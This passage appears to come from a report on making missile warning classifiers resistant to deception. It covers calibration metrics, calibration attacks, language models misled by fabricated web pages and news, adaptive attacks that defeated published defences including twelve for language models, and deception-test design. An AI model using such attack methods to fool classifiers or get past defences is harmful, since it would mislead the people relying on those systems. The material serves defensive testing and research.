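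The senators also wondered whether anyone could write checklists for every scenario. Nobody can, but a checklist for unfamiliar inputs can have operators check which sensors are working, which path carried the report, what independent evidence should arrive and when, and which reversible steps are available. Bruce Blair, a nuclear security expert who knew Petrov, thought it mattered that Petrov's training had not taught him to accept a computer's assessment as final. Such a checklist would leave room for that doubt regardless of who is on duty.

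### A decision table for designers

The table combines separate anomaly reporting with abstention. Designers still have to set the limits based on their own costs and how long each check takes.

| Situation | What the system should do | How to limit deception |
|---|---|---|
| High threat score, familiar input | Raise the alarm and seek confirmation from a different kind of sensor | Do not count the low anomaly score as evidence of an attack, since a good fake would have one too |
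| High threat score, anomalous input, time to check | Abstain, show both scores and request the missing evidence | Set a deadline after which an officer must decide, so that oddness cannot delay a response indefinitely |
| High threat score, anomalous input, no time to check, reversible response available | Take the reversible step and continue checking | Record how often this happens, and look for someone setting it off on purpose |
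| High threat score, anomalous input, only an irreversible response left | Do not let the anomalous input justify the response by itself | Plan forces that can survive without an immediate response, so that a late fake cannot force the decision |
| Low threat score, anomalous input | Raise no alarm, but keep tracking the object and send the case for review | Let a report from another sensor reopen the case automatically |
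| Sudden burst of anomalous inputs | Group similar cases and look for a common fault or source | Reserve some checking capacity for cases with high threat scores |
| Known fault in one message path | Disregard that path until engineers have repaired it | Keep direct sensor feeds open, and judge new reports from them as usual |

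## Measuring calibration when inputs are deceptive

The limits in the decision table work only if the classifier is well calibrated, so that officers can treat its scores as probabilities. Engineers usually check calibration on untampered data, and a good result there is little evidence that the classifier will stay calibrated when someone tampers with its inputs.

### The Brier score and expected calibration error

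The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and what happened:

Brier score = (1 ÷ *N*) × sum of (score − outcome)²

Here *N* is the number of events, and the outcome is 1 for a real threat and 0 for anything else. A perfect program gets 0, and one that always answers 0.5 gets 0.25.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts events with similar scores into groups and compares each group's average score with its share of real threats:

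ECE = sum over groups of (share of events in the group) × |average score − share of real threats|

The table applies both measures to ten invented events.

| Score | Events | Real threats | Share real | Gap between score and share | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 0.23 | 0.83 |

The squared errors add up to 1.38, so the Brier score is 0.138. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.23, which is about 0.12.

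ECE and the Brier score can rank programs differently. Three of the ten events were real threats, so a program that gave every event a score of 0.3 would have an ECE of zero, even though its scores would not distinguish a missile from a fire. Its Brier score would be 0.21, worse than 0.138, because the Brier score also depends on how well a program separates threats from everything else.

Research on image classifiers mostly uses a variant of ECE that compares the program's confidence in its chosen answer with how often that answer is right. Under this variant, a threat score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence in "harmless".

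### How a good average hides bad alarms

Suppose a classifier examines 1,622 harmless events in a year. It gives 1,612 of them a score of 0.001 and the other ten a score of 0.95. All ten high scores are false alarms, and an officer who believes them is badly wrong each time. Yet the ECE is only 0.007 and the Brier score 0.006, because both metrics average over all 1,622 events and only ten have bad scores.

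*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar blind spot for AI models that act on their own. Standard calibration measures do not capture actions that these models may take only very rarely.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found that language models were overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A model can therefore look better calibrated on a mix of easy and hard cases than on either kind alone.

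The result also depends on how engineers choose the groups. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, call the usual method "notoriously unreliable" for this reason. Without some assumption about how the share of threats changes with the score, an estimate can stay wrong however much data engineers collect. One reasonable assumption is that a higher score never means a lower share of threats. Ciosek and colleagues derive an upper bound on the calibration error that holds under this assumption, but with 1,622 events, one term of the bound alone exceeds 0.06 at 95% confidence, almost ten times the ECE in the example.

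For a warning system, the most informative figures are those for the highest scores, given with raw counts, such as ten events with an average score of 0.95, none of which were real.

### Calibration belongs to a mix of inputs

Suppose a classifier gives 100 inputs a score of 0.9 and 90 of them are real threats, so it is perfectly calibrated at that score. A deceiver then adds 20 false inputs that also score 0.9. Now 90 of 120 are real, or 75%. The ECE for this group rises from zero to 0.15 and the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.21, although the classifier has not changed.

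Kalita and Singh describe methods that sometimes let software adjust to a new mix of classes by re-estimating each class's share from unlabelled data and correcting the scores to match. Like Elkan's base-rate correction, these methods fail when a deceiver makes harmless inputs look like threats.

The correction can then make calibration worse. Suppose the classifier in the example also gives 900 harmless inputs a score of zero. When the 20 fakes arrive, more inputs look like threats, so the software's estimate of how common threats are goes up. A standard correction would then raise the score of the 120 inputs from 0.90 to about 0.92, even though the true share of threats among them has fallen to 75%. The mistake would be revealed only if someone found out what the inputs were and labeled them.

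### Attacks on confidence

A deceiver can also damage calibration by altering inputs that are already there. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied changes that shift a classifier's confidence but leave its chosen label alone, unlike attacks that aim to change the label. The simpler version of the attack needs only the classifier's scores and works by trial and error. There are four types:

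- An underconfidence attack makes the classifier as unsure as possible.
- An overconfidence attack pushes its confidence towards 100%.
- A maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones.
- A random confidence attack gives each input an arbitrary confidence, which looks less suspicious than extreme values but carries almost no information.

Obadinma and colleagues attacked two common kinds of image classifier, ResNet and the Vision Transformer, on everyday photographs, pictures of objects and German traffic signs. The table shows the ECE for some of these tests.

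| Attack | ResNet, everyday photographs | Vision Transformer, everyday photographs | ResNet, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.064 | 0.019 |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.572 | 0.396 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.043 | 0.029 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.616 | 0.419 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.549 | 0.399 |

Accuracy stayed the same, so monitoring only the labels would not have revealed the attack. For a classifier with accuracy *q* and *K* classes, the highest possible ECE under such an attack is 1 − *q* ÷ *K*. A two-class threat classifier that is right 99% of the time could therefore have an ECE of about 0.5.

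Overconfidence attacks did little harm in these tests because the classifiers were right 88 to 97% of the time, so most of the extra confidence was justified. They could do more harm to a missile classifier, because most events that look somewhat like a missile may be harmless, and the alarm depends on the score as well as the label. If a harmless hot spot scores 0.6, its most likely label is already "missile", but a system with a threshold of 0.9 does not raise an alarm. An attack that raises the score to 0.95 sets off a false alarm without changing the label.

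Lowering confidence was easier than raising it. Starting from about 90% confidence on everyday photographs, the attack on ResNet typically needed six tries to lower confidence by ten points and 31 to raise it by as much. Against the Vision Transformer, it needed nine tries to lower confidence and 884 to raise it. In a two-class threat classifier, lowering confidence in "harmless" raises the threat score, up to 0.5. The easier attack could therefore push many harmless events into the range where the classifier abstains and overwhelm the people who have to check them.

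Detectors performed poorly against these attacks. One had an AUROC of 100 (perfect detection) on ordinary adversarial examples of everyday photographs, but 70.5 on underconfidence attacks and 52.3 on overconfidence attacks. Random guessing would score 50.

The defences had mixed success. Temperature scaling, the most common way to calibrate a neural network, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them into probabilities. With it, ResNet had an ECE of 0.034 on everyday photographs, but 0.643 under the maximum miscalibration attack. Training on ordinary adversarial examples reduced the ECE under attack to 0.431 but lowered accuracy by nine points. Obadinma and colleagues' own method, compression scaling, achieved the best result on these photographs, an ECE of 0.218 under attack.

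Compression scaling would be a poor choice for missile warning because it would turn doubtful alarms into confident ones. It raises low confidence scores, on the assumption that an accurate classifier is usually right and that attacks do most of their damage by lowering its confidence.

Another approach is to accept that fakes will score higher than ordinary inputs and move the threshold. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) does this for software that checks whether a picture is genuine. Its developers attack a set of generated pictures, record the resulting scores, and set the threshold so that only a small, chosen share would pass. This limit applies only to the attack used in calibration, so a defender who expects another kind has to repeat the procedure.

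### Worst-case bounds

A defence that withstands known attacks may fail against new ones, so some researchers try to bound the damage from every attack up to a certain size. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) raised a classifier's ECE from 0.037 to 0.472 on a standard collection of photographs, without changing its answers, by altering each pixel value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The ECE of a classifier trained to withstand attacks started higher, at 0.090, but rose to at most 0.135.

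Their method builds on classifiers that average their answers over many noisy copies of an input. For such a classifier, one can prove that no change smaller than a certain radius alters the label, and that the confidence stays between two limits. These limits give the worst possible Brier score, which occurs when every right answer has its lowest allowed confidence and every wrong answer its highest. Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions with 90% confidence and gets nine right, for a Brier score of 0.09. If attacks can move each confidence only between 80% and 100%, the worst case is (9 × 0.04 + 1) ÷ 10, or 0.136.

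This bound is exact, given the limits on confidence. The worst ECE is harder to find, because a small change can move an event into another group. Emde and colleagues search for it numerically, but the search could miss a higher ECE, so the result is an approximation and not a guarantee.

On small photographs, the best classifiers had an approximate worst-case ECE of 0.10 at a radius of 0.05, 0.27 at 0.2, 0.41 at 0.5 and 0.47 at 1. Even a radius of 1 is small, since an attacker can change only one of a photograph's 3,072 brightness values from zero to full, or all of them by about 1.8%. The bounds cover only predictions whose label the method can certify. At a radius of 1, fewer than 40% of photographs had a certified and correct label.

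Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, wanted a bound for each score group, which is closer to what a warning centre needs, and one that works with any existing classifier. It has three parts:

bound = gap on ordinary data + margin for small samples + *L* × *R*

*R* is the radius of the attack and *L* is the fastest rate at which confidence changes for any input in the group. Suppose a group of 100 inputs has a gap of 0.05 on ordinary data. The margin for a group this size is about 0.14. If *L* is 0.5 and *R* is 0.1, the last part of the bound is 0.05, so the bound is about 0.24. For a group of ten inputs, the margin alone would be 0.43.

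Fillioux and colleagues tested the method at a radius of 0.1 in 220 settings, which combined 11 medical image tasks, four classifiers and five kinds of disturbance. On data similar to the calibration data, the bound held for 90 to 99% of score groups. The error measured under a particular attack failed as an upper bound for more than half of the groups. This matters for testing missile classifiers because the error in one test is an estimate, and the error in the next may well be higher.

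But the bound is loose. For two Vision Transformers and a ResNet, the average gap between the bound and the actual error ranged from 0.32 to 0.59. With a bound of 0.45, an officer who sees a score of 0.9 knows only that at least 45% of such inputs should be real. The bound also failed more often when the data came from a different source, and for the ResNet it held for between 23% and 57% of groups in that case.

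The term "certification" overstates what this method provides. The method estimates *L* from how fast confidence changes at each original input, but confidence may change faster a short distance away. The margin for small samples also doesn't cover an attack that turns right answers into wrong ones. Fillioux and colleagues call the work an exploratory first step.

### Language models that read false evidence

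Fabricated reports can deceive a model without small changes to pixels. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four fast decision models, which choose an action and state a probability without writing out any reasoning. Each of 1,440 simulated web pages contained numbers and a question with a definite answer, such as whether A is greater than B. The researchers added a comment that either asserted a false answer or gave the numbers a false meaning, for example that "A" stood for −2 when the page said 2.

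On clean pages, the models were well calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.026. False answers raised it to 0.367 and false meanings to 0.361. When one model, Jev 1.13, read false answers, its accuracy fell from 95% to 37%, but its average confidence fell only from 93% to 83%. A stricter confidence threshold would not have helped much, because among the tasks this model had solved on clean pages and now got wrong, three quarters of the answers had a confidence of at least 80%.

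The next version, Jev 1.14, was far better calibrated on false answers (an ECE of 0.069) but worse on false meanings (0.528, up from 0.411). This difference would not have been visible in a single figure for "calibration under deception".

A little reasoning greatly improved accuracy. Li and colleagues compared a fast model with a slower one built on the same base, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, on 48 of the tasks. Told to treat outside claims with caution, the fast model answered 39% of the poisoned questions correctly. The slower one wrote a few words of reasoning and got 96% right, but took 1.9 seconds on average instead of 0.3. That would only just meet the Pentagon's preference for alerts within two seconds. The test measured accuracy, not calibration, and its inputs still included the correct numbers. When an analyst's software reads a fabricated report, it may have no true record to compare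 it with.

In the full set of tasks, the same instruction to be cautious made false answers less effective against all four fast models, but it also made false meanings more effective against three of them.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, attacked programs that forecast events from news. For 500 questions with known outcomes, they added fabricated articles to a collection of 17 million real ones. Five false articles per question, written to push each forecast in the wrong direction, raised the best program's Brier score from 0.184 to 0.372. Five balanced articles raised it only to 0.227. Another program's forecast that the digital currency Tether would become insolvent in 2025 rose from 15% to 95%.

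In Lu and Zhang's tests, the program with the best Brier score on real news was more vulnerable to fake articles than a less careful version of itself. It kept only the five articles that seemed most relevant, and the fakes, which they had commissioned for the question, seemed very relevant. On average, 3.7 of the five were fake, compared with 4.1 of the ten that the other version kept.

When all the false articles argued that the event would not happen, the best program's Brier score improved slightly, from 0.184 to 0.177, even though the articles reversed 65% of the forecasts that had been above one half. Only 15% of the events happened, so lowering every forecast improved the average score. Someone who wanted to hide an attack could feed a warning system the same kind of false evidence, and its calibration report would improve.

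Lu and Zhang used small models, and larger ones may be harder to mislead. But *The Facade of Truth* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, and found that in the hardest setting, fabricated evidence cut their accuracy at recognising false claims by 44 to 83% in relative terms.

A program that states its confidence in words has a similar weakness. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) used typing errors, synonyms and strings of added words to reduce older models' average stated confidence by up to 30%. Most of the defences they tried did not help or made the problem worse.

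Newer calibration methods take misleading evidence into account. *CaliDist* (2026) distracts a model with misleading text and adjusts its confidence according to how much the answer shifts. This may catch a model whose answer wavers, but a good fabrication could make a wrong answer very stable. *NOVA* (2026) sorts the passages a model reads into those that support the right answer, those that support a wrong one, those that are related but insufficient, and those that are irrelevant. A warning centre could report calibration separately for each kind. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) attaches a confidence to each statement in an answer. This lowered the ECE on factual questions, but the method failed on questions built on a false premise, and a deceiver might phrase a report that way.

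### What carries over to missile warning

Across the experiments, good calibration on clean data did not predict calibration under deception. There is no obvious reason why missile classifiers would be an exception, but the specific numbers are much less likely to apply to them.

Engineers can check the calibration of a classifier's scores for missile launches, but not of its scores for an attack on North America, because the records contain no real attack. Simulated attacks would test only whether the scores match the designers' idea of an attack. It seems better to have the classifier score launches and to calculate the chance of an attack separately, using an openly stated base rate.

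The certified bounds, like Tramèr's proof about detectors, cover only changes of limited size, so they do not apply to a replayed radar echo or an inserted launch report. They could still help against sensor noise or slight tampering. The language model results are closer to the real problem, since a fabricated report takes much the same form in an arithmetic test, a news forecaster's input or an intelligence analyst's software.

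The share of deceptive inputs is also unknown, and in nearly all these experiments the researchers tested an extreme case by altering every input in the attacked set. If a deceiver instead poisoned one page in 100 in the tests by Li and colleagues, the average ECE could rise from 0.026 to at most 0.029, a change that people doing routine monitoring would probably attribute to chance. A supplier could truthfully report either 0.03 or 0.37 for the same models, depending on the share of deceptive inputs it chose for the test.

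### A proposal: calibration as a curve

One remedy would be to report calibration for a whole range of assumed shares of deception. This is a proposal, not established practice. For each group of high scores, engineers would plot the share of real threats against the share of deceptive inputs:

share real = *c* × (1 − *a*) × *b* ÷ ((1 − *a*) × *b* + *a* × *h*)

- *a* is the assumed share of deceptive inputs among everything the system examines.
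- *b* is the share of ordinary inputs that land in the score group.
- *c* is the share of those ordinary inputs that are real threats.
- *h* is the share of deceptive inputs that land in the group.

Engineers can measure *b* and *c* on ordinary data and estimate *h* by trying to deceive the system. They have to assume only *a*. The table shows the curve for a classifier with *c* at 90% and *b* at 1%, against a skilled deceiver and a clumsy one.

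| Assumed share of deceptive inputs (*a*) | Share real if half of the fakes score 0.9 | Share real if 5% of the fakes score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 86% |
| 1 in 10 | 14% | 58% |

Few ordinary inputs score 0.9, so even a small share of fakes can outnumber them at that score. The same effect produces the 1/*d* limit on what any evidence can prove.

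Nobody can say how much deception there is, but the curve lets officers discuss whether it is likely to exceed a specific limit. If a response requires a 50% chance that the threat is real, the score justifies responding as long as fewer than about 1.6% of inputs are deceptive when the deceiver is skilled, or about 14% when the deceiver is clumsy. A buyer can compare two classifiers by these limits and might prefer one that is slightly worse on clean data but much harder to fool.

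The curve also has weaknesses. A deceiver who learns from failures will raise *h* over time, so engineers need separate curves for deceivers with different levels of knowledge, and should redraw them whenever the software changes. In a crisis, *c* may also change because real threats become more common. Since *h* comes from a limited number of trials against deceivers imagined by the testers, each curve is better drawn as a wide band than as a line.

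## Designing and running a deception test

To calculate the calibration curve, engineers need a value for *h*, the share of fakes that reach a high score. They can estimate it only by running a deception test, in which they deliberately try to cause false alarms. The test must also measure how many real attacks the system still detects, because a system that never raises an alarm would have no false alarms either.

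### The procedure

1. Fix the decision that the alarm feeds. An alarm that asks an officer to look at a screen can be wrong more often than one that sends bomber crews to their aircraft. If nobody has fixed the decision, a supplier can excuse any successful fake by arguing that someone would have noticed it later.
2. Choose the deceiver's aims, access and budget from the threat model. The budget includes time, money, computing power and the number of tries. An attack that fails after a day may succeed after a month, so "the system resisted deception" means little unless the testers also report what they spent.
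3. Assemble separate sets of clean, naturally odd and deceptive inputs, along with simulated attacks. Good results on odd inputs are weak evidence about deceptive ones. *ATLAS* (2026), a collection of tests for lidar software, exists because earlier collections covered bad weather, sensor noise and missing laser beams but largely ignored deliberate attacks.
4. Keep the testers apart from the developers. Developers who can see the test data will tune the classifier to it, even without meaning to. The testers also need a copy of the software that runs. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, selected 211 papers that described defences against adversarial examples and came with public code, but could get the code from only 46 of them to work. A contract should therefore require a working copy.
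5. Give the attackers time to adapt to the defence, and tell them how it works.
6. Arrange to score each sensor channel and the whole chain, from the sensor to the decision in step 1.
7. Set the pass marks before the first trial, for missed attacks as well as false alarms. Otherwise people will be tempted to choose marks that the system has already met.
8. Run the test, and repeat it after every change to the model or a sensor. Retraining can remove an old weakness and create a new one, so the attackers have to start again and not just replay the fakes that worked last time.

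### Why the attackers must adapt

A fixed test uses the same fakes against every system, so developers can learn to block those fakes without making their system harder to fool with others. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the fakes to get past it.

Carlini and Wagner's defeat of ten detectors in 2017 was an early example, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists later ones. Researchers examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted for 2018. Seven relied on hiding the gradient, which shows an attacker how to change each part of an input to raise the score fastest. A standard attack follows the gradient and stops when it finds none, but the inputs that fool the classifier still exist. Adaptive attacks got past all seven defences. Another team broke all 13 defences it examined from 2018 to 2020. By March 2025,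 Carlini and colleagues had counted more than thirty published defences that later work had shown to be ineffective.

Defences in newer fields have also proved weaker against adapted attacks than earlier tests suggested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences for language models. Most had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In privacy research, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examined defences meant to stop outsiders from reconstructing a model's training data. With simple changes, the attacks recovered much more of that data than the fixed versions had.

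Adaptive tests take a lot of resources, their results depend on how good the attackers are, and two systems that faced different attacks are hard to compare. Fixed tests are more repeatable, though their results also depend on the settings. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that many models that had seemed reliable did much worse once researchers adopted AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks with no settings to adjust. It makes sense to use fixed fakes to compare versions and catch old weaknesses, and adaptive attackers to decide whether the system passes.

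AI agents can do some of the attackers' work. In early 2025, the agents that Carlini and colleagues tested broke 13 to 21% of 51 real defences without help. Agents are much better now, so those figures are out of date. One agent that broke 13% of the real defences broke 75% of a set of simplified versions written for teaching. Testers should therefore attack the actual software, because results against a simplified version may not carry over.

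### An example from self-driving cars

*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most complete published deception tests. It introduces a filter that removes the phantom objects roadside mirrors can create in a car's lidar data. These phantoms consist of genuine reflections of the car's own laser pulses, so defences that look for injected signals work poorly against them. Two older defences missed all 191 phantoms in a set of real recordings.

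The researchers ran simulated drives under four conditions, with ten drives for each condition at each of two mirror angles:

- a clear road, with the filter on
- a mirror board with its reflection switched off
- the attack, without the filter
- the attack, with the filter

The car stopped for the phantom in all 20 undefended attack drives and in none of the other 60. The control with the board but no reflection shows that the reflection caused the stops, not the board. In further drives at one angle, a second car followed the first. It crashed into the first in all five undefended attack drives and in none of the drives under the other conditions.

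Scoring only one part of the chain would have been misleading. On the real recordings, one widely used detection program labelled the phantom a car in just 13 of 216 scans, which makes the attack look weak. But the planning software stops for any obstacle in the car's path, whatever its label. In the three recordings with the largest mirror, a phantom obstacle came close enough to the path to risk a stop in 41 of 85 scans, which the filter reduced to one.

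Bouferroum and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows every setting of the filter. The filter relies partly on phantoms being darker than their surroundings, so the researchers made the phantoms about twice as bright. In one set of simulations, the filter then removed 81.6% of the phantom data, down from 98.7%. But the car still never stopped in ten complete drives with the brighter phantom. In a missile warning system too, a weakness in one component matters mainly if it changes the final decision.

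An independent team would probably start with the gaps in the test. The developers chose the adaptive attacks themselves and left out curved and moving mirrors. At 35 km/h, the filter missed the phantom in one of five drives at each of two angles, because the phantom appeared in only three scans and the filter needs at least four. Such a brief phantom barely registered in the car's tracking software, but a patient attacker might find a way to make short appearances affect the car.

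Testing only in simulation can make a detector look better than it is. Bouferroum and colleagues trained five published detectors on simulated drives to compare them with their own program. On new simulated drives, the five detectors found at least 96.6% of the phantom data, but on real recordings they removed far more genuine data than phantom data. Missile warning tests will have to rely heavily on simulated attacks, so testers should compare the simulator's output with recordings of real launches before they trust it.

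*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examines whether a car's safety controls can still prevent harm after a filter has let false data through. A warning centre needs the same kind of test, in which the testers assume that a fake has got past every classifier and find out what would still stop it.

### How many trials

Suppose a system raises a false alarm on a share *p* of harmless events. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a false alarm is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Setting this chance to 5% gives a simple approximation, known as the rule of three:

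highest plausible false alarm rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 30,000 trials without a false alarm, testers can be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, because a rate that high or higher would produce such a run at most 5% of the time. Supporting the same claim takes about 47,000 trials if the test allows one false alarm and about 63,000 if it allows two.

A small test without false alarms is weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is low. With ten trials the exact limit is 26%, so a car that stops for a phantom one time in four could still complete ten simulated drives without stopping. This limit also assumes that the trials are independent. The ten drives in each of Bouferroum and colleagues' conditions differed only in the timing of the software's start-up, so they were closer to repeats of a single drive. Likewise, testers who make 30,000 inputs by adding noise to 300 recorded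 events may have only 300 independent trials, which support a limit of 1%.

A test that allows no false alarms can also fail good systems. A system with a true rate of 1 false alarm in 100,000, ten times better than required, would still fail about a quarter of the time, and its supplier could reasonably ask for a retest. But a system with a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing one test and a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The rules for retesting must therefore be set before the first test, and the final report should include every attempt.

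The rule of three doesn't apply to a deceiver who chooses the inputs, because the rate it limits is an average over events like those in the test. Suppose a classifier gives a false alarm on one in a million variations of a harmless event. It has a 97% chance of getting through 30,000 random trials without a false alarm. A deceiver with a copy of the classifier could try ten million variations in private and expect to find about ten that work. Using one of them every time would make the false alarm rate for the deceiver's inputs close to 100%.

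For adaptive attacks, the number of independent attackers matters more than the number of inputs. If ten teams each try for a month and all fail, the same arithmetic suggests that fewer than 26% of similar teams would succeed with that budget. A real deceiver may be more skilled than any of the teams, so it also helps to report how long each successful team took. A system that can be deceived in two hours is much more vulnerable than one that takes four weeks to deceive.

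### A sample test matrix

The following results are invented. Three systems each raise an alarm only if an infrared channel and a radar channel both do. An attack sent for a further check counts as detected if the check finishes before the deadline.

| What the testers counted | Trials | Pass mark | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless events that raised an alarm | 30,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
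| Ordinary harmless events sent for a further check | 30,000 | At most 1,500 | 900 | 300 | 1,350 |
| Naturally odd harmless events that raised an alarm | 1,000 | At most 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Fakes prepared in advance that raised an alarm | 1,000 | At most 20 | 12 | 2 | 15 |
| Adaptive attempts that raised an alarm | 400 | At most 40 | 212 | 18 | 36 |
| Simulated attacks missed | 1,000 | At most 20 | 11 | 94 | 14 |
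| Simulated attacks of an unfamiliar kind missed | 200 | At most 10 | 7 | 71 | 9 |

More than half of the adaptive attempts fooled System A. Without adaptive attackers, it would have passed the test and looked slightly better than C, because it would have missed fewer attacks and needed fewer checks.

System B has the fewest false alarms in every row, partly because it raises so few alarms that it misses 9% of ordinary attacks and more than a third of unfamiliar ones. To find out whether B is harder to fool than C, the testers could lower B's threshold until it misses only 14 attacks in 1,000, as C does, and then repeat the deception attempts. If 90 of 400 attempts succeeded at the new threshold, B would be easier to fool than C.

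Only System C passes, and its margin on adaptive attempts is small. A system fooled by such attempts 11% of the time would still score 36 or lower in roughly one test in nine. The row for ordinary harmless events doesn't help to choose between the systems, even though it covers by far the most trials.

The results for the separate channels help to explain why A failed. They cover the same 400 adaptive attempts.

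| Channels that raised an alarm | System A | System C |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared | 240 | 120 |
| Radar | 224 | 80 |
| Both, if the channels failed independently | 134 | 24 |
| Both, as observed | 212 | 36 |

In system A, nearly every fake that fooled the radar channel also fooled the infrared channel. The two channels probably share something the attackers exploited, such as training labels or a piece of software, and engineers should look for it before improving either classifier. System C also has more joint failures than expected, but the excess is small and could arise because some teams were better than others at fooling both channels.

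The success rates also help in judging later alarms. Attempts succeed 53% of the time against A and 9% of the time against C. If deceivers tried equally often against both, they would fool A about six times as often, so even A's best evidence of an attack would be worth about a sixth as much as C's.

### When the test becomes the false alarm

Testing a warning system can cause the false alarms that testing is supposed to prevent. Test data caused a false alarm in November 1979, and four months later it caused two more in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) contains two memos about these later incidents, both written within two days.

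On 5 March 1980, engineers were testing a new Pave Paws radar, not yet in service, in the western United States. Two simulations went as planned. In a third, the software matched a simulated target to a real one and sent the result to NORAD, which opened a missile display conference within about a minute. The staff immediately recognised the error.

The next day, NORAD ran a test with a satellite ground station in Australia. This time the organisers had given everyone involved 72 hours' notice, switched on warning lights in the command centre and kept a voice line open to all the users. Someone at the station put a switch in the wrong position, and the test data went out as real. According to the Joint Chiefs' memo, the mistake was made by the operator in Australia, but according to the memo from the Pentagon's research office, an operator at Buckley had given the wrong order. Because of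 the precautions, everybody knew at once what had happened, and no forces reacted.

The alarm of 6 June 1980 was more serious, because bomber crews started their engines. NORAD had deliberately rerun its live system in the configuration that had failed three days earlier, and a White House memo of 6 June describes the new false data as almost identical to the old. NORAD's separate test facility was not yet running; Hart and Goldwater say it began limited operation on 29 September. The facility might not have reproduced the fault anyway, because the suspect chip was in the live equipment.

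These cases suggest several rules:

- Test on a separate copy with no connection to the live displays or outgoing lines. A switch or a software setting is not enough, since one mistake can undo it.
- If a fault exists only in the live equipment, move the warning work to a backup and disconnect the suspect equipment's outgoing lines before trying to reproduce it.
- Mark every piece of test data, and make every program pass the mark on. If software combines a simulated target with a real one, the result should carry the mark too, and the real data should also remain available separately.
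- Make real transmission the step that requires extra action during a test. A single wrong switch should leave the data marked as a test.
- Keep another sensor on watch, because a station in test mode may be unable to report a real launch.
- Tell every command post when the test starts and ends, keep a voice line open, and stop if a crisis or a real warning begins.

An intruder who could mark real data as test data could hide an attack, so the marks need cryptographic signatures. The live system should also alert its crew whenever marked data arrive outside a scheduled test.

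The strongest objection to these rules is that they make the test unrealistic. A deceiver gives no notice, and a crew that expects a fake will find one quickly. An unannounced test of the live system would best show whether people and software together can recognise a deception. But advance notice was the main reason the mistake on 6 March did no harm. During an unannounced test, a rival might see bombers preparing to take off without knowing that they were part of a test.

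Unannounced tests on a live nuclear warning system seem too risky. Testers can get much of the same information by sending live sensor data to a separate copy of the system and adding fake data at times its operators don't know. They can also test crews in a training centre, where people know that deception is possible but not when it will come. Neither method shows exactly what officers would do if they believed an attack was real, but that uncertainty is worth accepting. Unannounced tests can be reasonable on an office network, where a false alarm wastes some analysts' time and a manager can call off the response.

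### What official guidance requires

The most relevant official rules are in the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024 and covers operational testing of systems that use AI, including missile defence. It requires an independent set of test data that developers never receive and that shares no examples with the data used to build the model. The set must contain familiar and unfamiliar examples and allow for "spurious or erroneous inputs", and it should grow over time.

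The manual also requires testers to evaluate the model as part of the complete system, together with its operators, and to examine the consequences of possible errors. Testing has to keep up with changes to the model and continue after the system enters service. These requirements fit the procedure above.

The requirements on deception are weaker. The manual says tests of the model itself "may include" its performance under adversarial attack, while it uses "must include" for tests of the model within the larger system. It gives robustness against adversarial inputs as an example of what to measure. A programme could plausibly satisfy this wording by testing against a fixed set of fakes, but the published defences described above had also passed tests of that kind. A buyer who wants tests with adaptive attackers should write them into the contract.

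The manual does not yet apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, because the Department of Defense considers test procedures for them immature. It would cover a classifier trained on labelled launches, but not a language model that summarises intelligence reports for the same warning centre.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible for many AI components". Their outputs are hard to predict and can change after a small change in the input, and developers update them so often that old results soon stop applying. The guidebook recommends mathematical proofs about the software where possible, and requirements that a practical test can check. "The system shall resist deception" is too vague to check, so the requirement could instead read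 "A team with a full copy of the software and 30 days shall cause an alarm in at most 10% of its attempts".

The guidebook also recommends involving testers from the start of development. This could compromise their independence, since people who helped shape a design may be reluctant to break it. One solution is to have some testers advise the developers while a separate team keeps the hidden data and carries out the attacks. The guidebook's advice is less binding than the manual's rules. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals set out what programmes must do and guidebooks describe how to do it.

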